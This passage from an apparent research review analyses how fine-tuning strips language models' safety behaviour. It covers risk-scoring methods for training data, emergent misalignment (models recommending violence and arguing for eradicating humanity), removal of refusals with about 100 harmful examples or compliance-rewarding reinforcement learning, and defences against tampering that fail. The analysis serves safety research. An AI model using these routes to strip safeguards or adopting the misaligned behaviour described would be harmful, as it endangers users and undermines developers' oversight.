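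To score an example, the method works out how the adapter would change each weight matrix after a single training step on that example alone. Call the change to matrix $m$ $\Delta W_m$. The method scales it to length 1, measures how far it points in the danger direction, subtracts how far it points in the safety direction, and adds up the results:

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert}\cdot\big(\hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m}\big).$$

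The scaling prevents short answers from getting high scores just because they produce large gradients. In one test, removing it cut the gap in attack success between the riskiest and safest groups from 69 points to 13.

The researchers ranked the examples in each dataset, took five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each group. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for one of their two danger directions.

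| Model and dataset | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3, Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 30.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

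Across both danger directions, the rates fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 cases. With the gradient method of He et al., they did so in one of six. That method ordered Dolly correctly for Llama 3.1 but not for Qwen3, where the group it ranked riskiest gave 3.5% and the group it ranked safest gave 15.6%.

The 10 out of 12 figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts damage. The method computes its scores from a partly trained version of the model, and the researchers preferred the version whose safety was most sensitive to further drift. In three cases they chose a lower-ranked version because, they explain, the top-ranked version's scores did not predict the damage consistently. Part of the method was therefore fitted to the result it was meant to predict. The partly trained versions also came from trial runs on Alpaca or Dolly, so some training was needed before scoring.

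One baseline ignores the model under test and uses an existing safety model to score how unsafe each example's text is. The average difference between its riskiest and safest groups was 44 points, compared with 50 for the new method. So even "benign" datasets contain examples that an ordinary content model rates as slightly unsafe, and those examples cause much of the harm. One high-risk Dolly example printed in *DataShield* is a child's question about faking an illness to miss school. Whether a dataset counts as harmless depends partly on how strictly it was filtered.

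Quantity also matters more with harmless data than with openly harmful data. When Wang and colleagues increased the Alpaca sample from 3,000 examples to 50,000, Qwen3's safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3, although the extra weight updates may have caused part of that fall. With LoRA, the damage from MisQA levelled off far sooner.

### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

Data that make a model stop refusing harmful questions don't always cause emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Pandey and colleagues found that two of their datasets made models far easier to jailbreak, but they found little change when they tested their models for toxicity, dishonesty and similar traits.

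In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

The most revealing control in "Emergent Misalignment" kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. The original examples differed in showing an assistant secretly harming someone who had asked for help. Inoculation prompting works in much the same way as the control, by adding a request for bad behaviour to the training prompts.

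Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite control in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. Broad misalignment was close to zero in these models. Since changing either the request or the answer alone can remove the effect, it must depend on how the two relate. A filter that scores prompts and answers separately would miss that relation.

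Betley and colleagues also trained models on small subsets of the insecure code, repeating the examples to keep the number of updates the same as for the full dataset. The models that saw fewer distinct examples became less misaligned, which suggests that variety matters more for emergent misalignment than for the loss of refusals. This may be because a model can learn a narrow habit from a few examples of flawed code, while a general tendency to do harm is the simplest thing to learn from many different ones.

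### Bad advice across domains and methods

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) wrote three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and fine-tuned models of several families and sizes on them. They also varied the method, using adapters of different sizes or training all the weights. Misalignment appeared throughout, even with a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest rank possible.

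This shows that emergent misalignment doesn't require a particular domain, model family or choice of trained parameters. These factors may still greatly affect how strong the effect is. Changing which parameters are trained also doesn't test a different training objective.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested a medical, a financial and a sports model on the same 168 prompts, with eight answers to each. The misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively. The financial model's rate was 7.7 points higher than the medical model's. The 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 3.5 points if all 1,344 answers per model were independent, and about 10 points if the eight answers to each prompt were no more informative than one. Answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so the true margin is probably somewhere between the two.

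The paper also measured how much training had raised the probability of fixed misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. On ten held-out pairs of answers, the average shift was 0.290 for medicine, 0.296 for finance and 0.290 for sport, so the domains barely differed on this measure. However, the medical model had written all the answers, which might make the measure less sensitive to harms typical of finance and sport.

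Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can also misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on each of their 13 datasets with the same settings and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions from the training domain, so a model trained on bad medical advice was not scored on medical questions. Models with nearly the same overall rate often had quite different profiles across the eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier work in which insecure code led to control-seeking and privacy violations, while incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. The choice of domain may therefore influence the form of the misalignment more than its overall rate. The study used only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so some of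 the differences between profiles could be due to chance.

The starting model contributes to the damage too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that a model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow training, could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. The paper also compared learning schedules on one dataset and found no strong case where a different schedule produced a better-behaved model at a similar training loss. On that evidence, a developer can't easily keep the narrow skill and avoid the misalignment by changing the schedule alone.

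### Predicting a change in character

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such changes before training. They chose a trait, such as malice, flattery or making things up, and had a model answer the same questions with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to avoid it. The difference between the model's average activations in the two cases gives a direction for the trait, called a persona vector.

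They scored each dataset by measuring how far its answers lie along this direction, subtracting the value for the model's own answers to the same prompts, and averaging the differences. These scores correlated strongly with how much the models showed the trait after fine-tuning. *DataShield* uses essentially the same calculation, with compliance as the trait, but scores each example separately instead of taking an average.

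The method goes beyond a content filter because it compares the dataset's answers with the model's own. A dataset of flattering answers should have much less effect on a model that already flatters than on one that doesn't. The method can also flag data with no obvious fault if the answers differ from the model's own in the relevant direction.

*DataShield* reports a correlation above 0.9 on all three of its models, but this is weaker evidence. The correlation is between the average scores of several collections of text and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant those texts are. The collections included stock phrases of acceptance and refusal, which are easy to tell apart. The correlation therefore shows that the direction captures compliance in a text, but not that it predicts the effect of training on that text. The separate training on high- and low-scoring examples is better evidence for prediction.

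### Does the prediction hold when the method changes?

Only one of these studies tests the ranking directly, and the result is encouraging. Wang and colleagues scored examples with a LoRA adapter, then trained all of Qwen3's weights on each of the five groups. The attack success rate fell in the predicted order, from 10.7% for the riskiest group to 7.8%, 5.3%, 3.8% and finally 2.6% for the safest.

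The amount of damage did change, however. With LoRA, the riskiest groups had taken the same model to between 41% and 71%, depending on the dataset and the danger direction. Full training isn't necessarily less damaging, because its learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's. When LoRA's own learning rate was cut to a fifth of its original value, the riskiest Dolly group led to only 13.9%, and the order of the groups again stayed the same. A score computed from the data can apparently rank examples by risk without predicting how much damage the worst will do.

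Scores also transferred fairly well between models. Scores computed on Llama 3.1 ranked the groups correctly for Qwen3. Scores computed on Qwen3 also ranked them correctly for Llama 3.1, but the "safest" group still led to a 28% attack success rate on that model. A developer who used another model's scores to find safe data could badly overestimate how safe it was.

All these tests used the SFT loss. There is a clear reason to expect trouble with DPO, because its training step depends on both answers in a pair. Let $a$ measure how far raising the probability of the chosen answer moves the weights in the danger direction, and let $b$ be the same quantity for the rejected answer. SFT on the chosen answer produces a push proportional to $a$. DPO produces one proportional to

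$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,(a-b),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between DPO's two shifts. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.3, the example looks risky under SFT and has no net push under DPO. If the rejected answer is a refusal with $b$ equal to −0.3, the difference doubles to 0.6. A score based only on the chosen answer is 0.3 in both cases.

ORPO should fall somewhere between the two because of its SFT term. Activation-based scores, such as those in *Persona Vectors* and *DataShield*, have a related limitation. They depend on the text and the starting model but not on the training method, so they would assign MisQA the same risk under IA3 and ORPO, although ORPO did far more damage.

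The rankings could still hold within each method. Researchers could test this by making two versions of the five groups of Dolly examples, one with a refusal as the rejected response to each prompt and one with a willing answer, and training on both with DPO and ORPO. If the groups kept their original order whichever rejected response was used, risk would look like a fairly stable property of the examples. If the order changed with the rejected response, a useful score would have to account for the whole preference pair and the training objective.

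## How far do the findings carry over to other datasets, models and measures?

The Shadow Alignment dataset has produced two very different results. In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained eight models on 100 of its examples, and the models then answered at least 98% of the harmful questions in their test. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues also used a set of 100, and their models had an average unsafety score of 0.44. The finding that training on a small harmful dataset can remove a model's refusals also holds for much larger models, but individual scores carry over poorly because they depend on the training method, the test questions and the rule for what counts as harmful.

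### One dataset, two scores

Almost everything except the dataset changed between the two studies.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, from the Llama 2, Falcon, InternLM, Baichuan 2 and Vicuna families | Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 2 |
| Training | SFT on all the weights | Six adapter methods, including DPO and ORPO |
| Test questions | 200, from the same generator as the training questions | 1,900, from four public benchmarks |
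| Kinds of harm in the test | Three, none of them in the training data | Ten, seven of them in the training data |
| What counts | Any answer that isn't a refusal | An answer that most of three judge models label unsafe |
| Score before harmful training | 0% to 25.5% | 0.02 to 0.53 |

The 2026 average includes methods that do little damage with any dataset. ORPO, the most effective method, scored 0.61 and LoRA scored 0.48, so counting only ORPO closes about a third of the gap to 0.98. Training all the weights might raise the score further, but Zhang and colleagues tried that only with MisQA, where the score averaged 0.71 and did not exceed 0.80 on any model. This suggests that some of the remaining gap comes from the test.

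The choice of which grades count as harmful can substantially change a score by itself. By human ratings on a five-grade scale, the same answers from Yang and colleagues' larger Llama 2 model would score 0.76 if only the most harmful grade counted, 0.94 if the two most harmful grades counted and 0.98 if the three most harmful counted.

This may also explain why two studies from 2023 appear to disagree. After training on 100 harmful examples, the smaller Llama 2 model scored 98.5% in Yang and colleagues' test but 80.0% in the test by Qi and colleagues, who counted only responses given the most harmful grade. Under that stricter rule, Yang and colleagues' figure for the larger model is 76%, much closer to Qi and colleagues' 80.0% for the smaller one.

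The scores also depend on which questions are asked. In the 2026 test, 255 of the 1,900 questions are about legal opinion, financial advice or health consultation, while the 2023 test had no such questions. If a model answered all 255 safely, its highest possible score would be 0.87.

Scoring the 2026 models on the 200 questions from 2023 would separate the effect of the test from the effect of the training, without any new training. If the models answered nearly all 200, the low score would come mostly from the new questions and judges. If they still refused many, the low score would come from the training methods or from better safeguards in the newer models.

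### Two datasets from one list

Zhang and colleagues base their claims about data on two harmful datasets, both derived from the OpenAI list of forbidden uses that *Do Anything Now* draws on. Agreement between these datasets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independently built ones.

The test set follows the same list, because Zhang and colleagues dropped any question that fitted none of MisQA's categories. Harms that OpenAI's list leaves out are therefore missing from both the training and the test data. Such a list can omit suicide and self-harm, human trafficking and animal abuse, which have separate categories in the two public safety datasets that the researchers used for repair. Some questions on those subjects may still have entered the test under a broader heading, such as illegal activity.

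Even if the two datasets were independent, they would reveal very little about a third. Suppose someone treats 0.52 and 0.44 as random draws from all harmful datasets and wants the average score for such datasets. The mean of the two is 0.48 and their standard deviation is 0.057. With only two values, the 95% interval is

$$0.48 \pm 12.7 \times \frac{0.057}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.48 \pm 0.51,$$

which covers nearly every possible score. Ten independent datasets with the same spread would narrow it to about ±0.04.

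The difference of 0.08 between MisQA and Shadow Alignment may understate how much the choice of harmful data can matter, partly because the two datasets have so much in common. The two harmful datasets that Pandey and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 differed by more, leading to average attack success rates 19 points apart.

### Larger and newer models

The four models in the 2026 study have between seven and nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but larger models don't seem to keep their refusals any better after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on this. Lermen and Rogers-Smith trained Llama 2 chat models of up to 70 billion parameters with quantised LoRA, which cut their refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards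 with 340 examples.

OpenAI ran a similar test on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

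Each of these studies shows that one procedure worked. None compares several datasets or methods on a large model, so the more detailed results of the 2026 study remain untested at that scale. It is unknown, for instance, whether ORPO's large lead on Gemma 2 would reappear in a model ten times the size or is specific to Gemma 2.

Closed models are harder to study because the provider controls part of the process. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets that make open models less safe, but its harmfulness score went down. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers, which would make it impossible to isolate the effect of the data.

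### How much a score moves by itself

Most scores in this field come from a single training run. Fraser and colleagues tested how far such scores can be trusted. They trained a small Llama model and a Mistral model on Alpaca and on Dolly, using the same number of examples from each. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random choices in training. Then they asked each model 440 unsafe questions from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and recorded the share it answered.

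Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. Scores varied most for the Llama model after four passes over Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. That range of 0.09 is slightly larger than the 0.08 gap between MisQA and Shadow Alignment.

The comparison sounds damaging, but it sets a single run against an average. With five runs, a range of 0.09 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. The gap between the datasets compares two averages of 24 runs each. If every run had that much independent noise, the standard error of the gap would be

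$$0.04\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{24}+\tfrac{1}{24}} \approx 0.01.$$

A gap of 0.08 is about seven times as large, so random seeds alone are very unlikely to have produced it.

Narrower comparisons in the 2026 study are much less certain. By the same estimate, the 95% margin is about 0.11 for the difference between two single runs and about 0.06 for the difference between two methods averaged over four models. ORPO's average lead over full-parameter SFT is 0.04, as is LoRA's over QLoRA, so either could disappear in a repeat. ORPO's lead of 0.71 over LoRA on Gemma 2 is too large to disappear in this way. These margins are only a rough guide, since they are based on the noise in one extreme case, in a smaller model trained on harmless data.

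Generating answers adds randomness, as well as training, because a language model usually picks each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Scores also varied when the researchers put the same questions to the same model five times. In one example, a model rebuked the user for requesting an attack on foreign students, then produced one when given the same request again.

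Small changes in set-up can also overturn a conclusion about whether a defence works. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks that its developers tried. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later studies, including one by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence is vulnerable, but showing that it is resistant takes a wider range of tests, because a defence that survives one set of seeds and training settings may fail under another.

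Fraser and colleagues also ran a control that helps show whether the data or the training process causes the harm. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself, then trained the model on those. It became far less harmful than it did with the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer after one pass through the data than before training, but slightly less safe by the end.

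The training procedure was the same in both cases, so the answers must account for most of the difference. The researchers conclude that the damage comes from content that is new to the model rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning. This conclusion is consistent with the methods that predict risk by comparing a dataset's answers with the model's own. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the original answers caused the harm, because self-written answers can differ from them in length, format and tone at once.

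### What 84% agreement can settle

Zhang and colleagues' judge models agreed with human labels on 84% of 200 answers. Errors on individual answers can cancel out in an average, so the 16% disagreement isn't a margin of error for the 0.08 gap between the datasets.

Judging errors that differ between the datasets could still create a gap, even if the rate of agreement is the same for both. Suppose that, for models trained on MisQA, the judges wrongly call 10% of all answers unsafe and 6% safe, and that these rates are reversed for models trained on Shadow Alignment. Agreement is 84% in both groups, but the errors raise the MisQA score by 0.04 and lower the Shadow Alignment score by 0.04, which creates a gap of 0.08 between equally harmful models. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern, but a single overall figure for agreement can't rule it out.

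Human labels for about 770 answers from each group of models could measure the difference in net error (false alarms minus misses) between the groups to within 0.04. With 100 answers from each, the margin would be 0.11, which is too wide to be useful.

The 84% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because two labellers often agree by chance. If each called a random half of the answers unsafe, they would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If about half of the 200 answers were unsafe, 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. Fraser and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between SORRY-Bench's judge and its human labels, so that judge may be considerably more reliable, even though its percentage agreement is similar.

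The voting rule is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe a majority vote in their main text, but an appendix requires "more than two" of the three judges to label an answer unsafe, which would mean all three. If the judges were independent and each caught 80% of unsafe answers, a unanimous vote would catch 51% of them and a majority vote 90%. The appendix is probably mistaken, since the limitations section also mentions a majority. If the appendix is right, all the scores are lower than a majority vote would make them, which would be another reason not to compare them with the 99% from 2023.

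### Willing or able?

An unsafety score mostly measures whether a model answers a request, and much less whether the answer would help anyone do harm. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, two models were asked for political insults, and SORRY-Bench's judge marked both as having complied. One wrote a mild remark about the economy, which a separate toxicity scorer rated 0.04 out of 1, while the other wrote a list of slurs, which scored 0.90.

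Like a category's unsafety score, a score on a test of ability is the product of two factors: the share of questions the model answers, $c$, and its success rate on those questions, $a$. Removing the model's refusals raises $c$ to 1 and shows any ability it already had, but only further learning can raise $a$.

Ordinary harmful fine-tuning seems to change $c$ and leave ability roughly unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested their eight models on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. After harmful training, the average scores changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points out of 100. A hundred examples are enough to change how a model responds but could hardly teach it a new field.

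Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss both more willing and more able to help with harmful tasks. They removed its refusals and trained separate versions on specialist biology and cybersecurity tasks, assuming an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They measured the results with benchmarks, most of which test harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills.

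In biology, the largest gain came where refusals had hidden what the model could do. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the specialist version scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals were rare, the specialist version remained below the expert level of 54%, even though its training included examples designed for that skill. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to better use of a web browser.

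Cybersecurity is a useful comparison because gpt-oss never refused those tests, even before further training. The researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a long series of steps, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Because $c$ was already 1 and $a$ changed little, the score could hardly rise.

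These results come from one open model from 2025, and later models could do more. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their specialist datasets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, so a larger effort might have achieved more. They didn't give rival open models the same training, so those models may look weaker by comparison than they are.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for testing models with and without their safeguards, found no sign in public documents that developers of open-weight models thoroughly test them for dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards. Developers more often report how frequently the released version refuses harmful requests, the property that harmful fine-tuning changes most easily.

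### When a large specialist dataset matters

The amount of data matters far more when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. To create this situation, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the others on general benchmarks but much worse on questions about biological threats.

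The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on specialist papers. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 weight updates and about 300 million tokens of text. Defences that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred updates.

A far smaller set of harmful questions and answers was enough to make models answer almost anything. Answers in the Shadow Alignment collection average about 170 words, so 100 of them come to about 17,000 words, or perhaps 22,000 tokens. The specialist text in *Deep Ignorance* contained about 150 million tokens, nearly 7,000 times as much distinct text. The models processed it twice, and the training still fell short of its goal.

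The filtered models had no safety training, so there were no refusals to remove, and their low scores reflect a lack of knowledge. A few hundred examples can be a large dataset for making a model willing to comply but a negligible one for teaching it a specialist subject. The curves for willingness, which level off early, therefore can't be used to predict how quickly a model learns such a subject.

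How thoroughly a developer filters the training data also seems to matter. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability and no such reduction. After both models had their refusals removed, they did about equally well on biology benchmarks, probably because the same facts appear in many documents and a model can still learn them from half of the text. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also differ in model size and tests.

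*Deep Ignorance* doesn't show whether the fine-tuning method affects how fast knowledge returns. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack twice with LoRA and twice on all the weights, but plotted the average of the four runs. Separate curves would be useful because LoRA restricts the changes training can make, which might matter more for learning new facts than for unlearning a habit of refusal.

Their benchmark is also a flawed measure of knowledge. Each question has four choices, so random guessing would score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and the ordinary model scored only about 50%. The researchers therefore relied on two harder versions. One leaves out the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and the other never shows the choices together. Even so, scores often went up when they trained filtered models on documents containing deliberately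 false biology. False documents can't teach correct facts, so the models had probably learnt to exploit patterns in the questions.

A model may be able to use dangerous knowledge that is not stored in its weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A defence that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics blocked this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. But no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.
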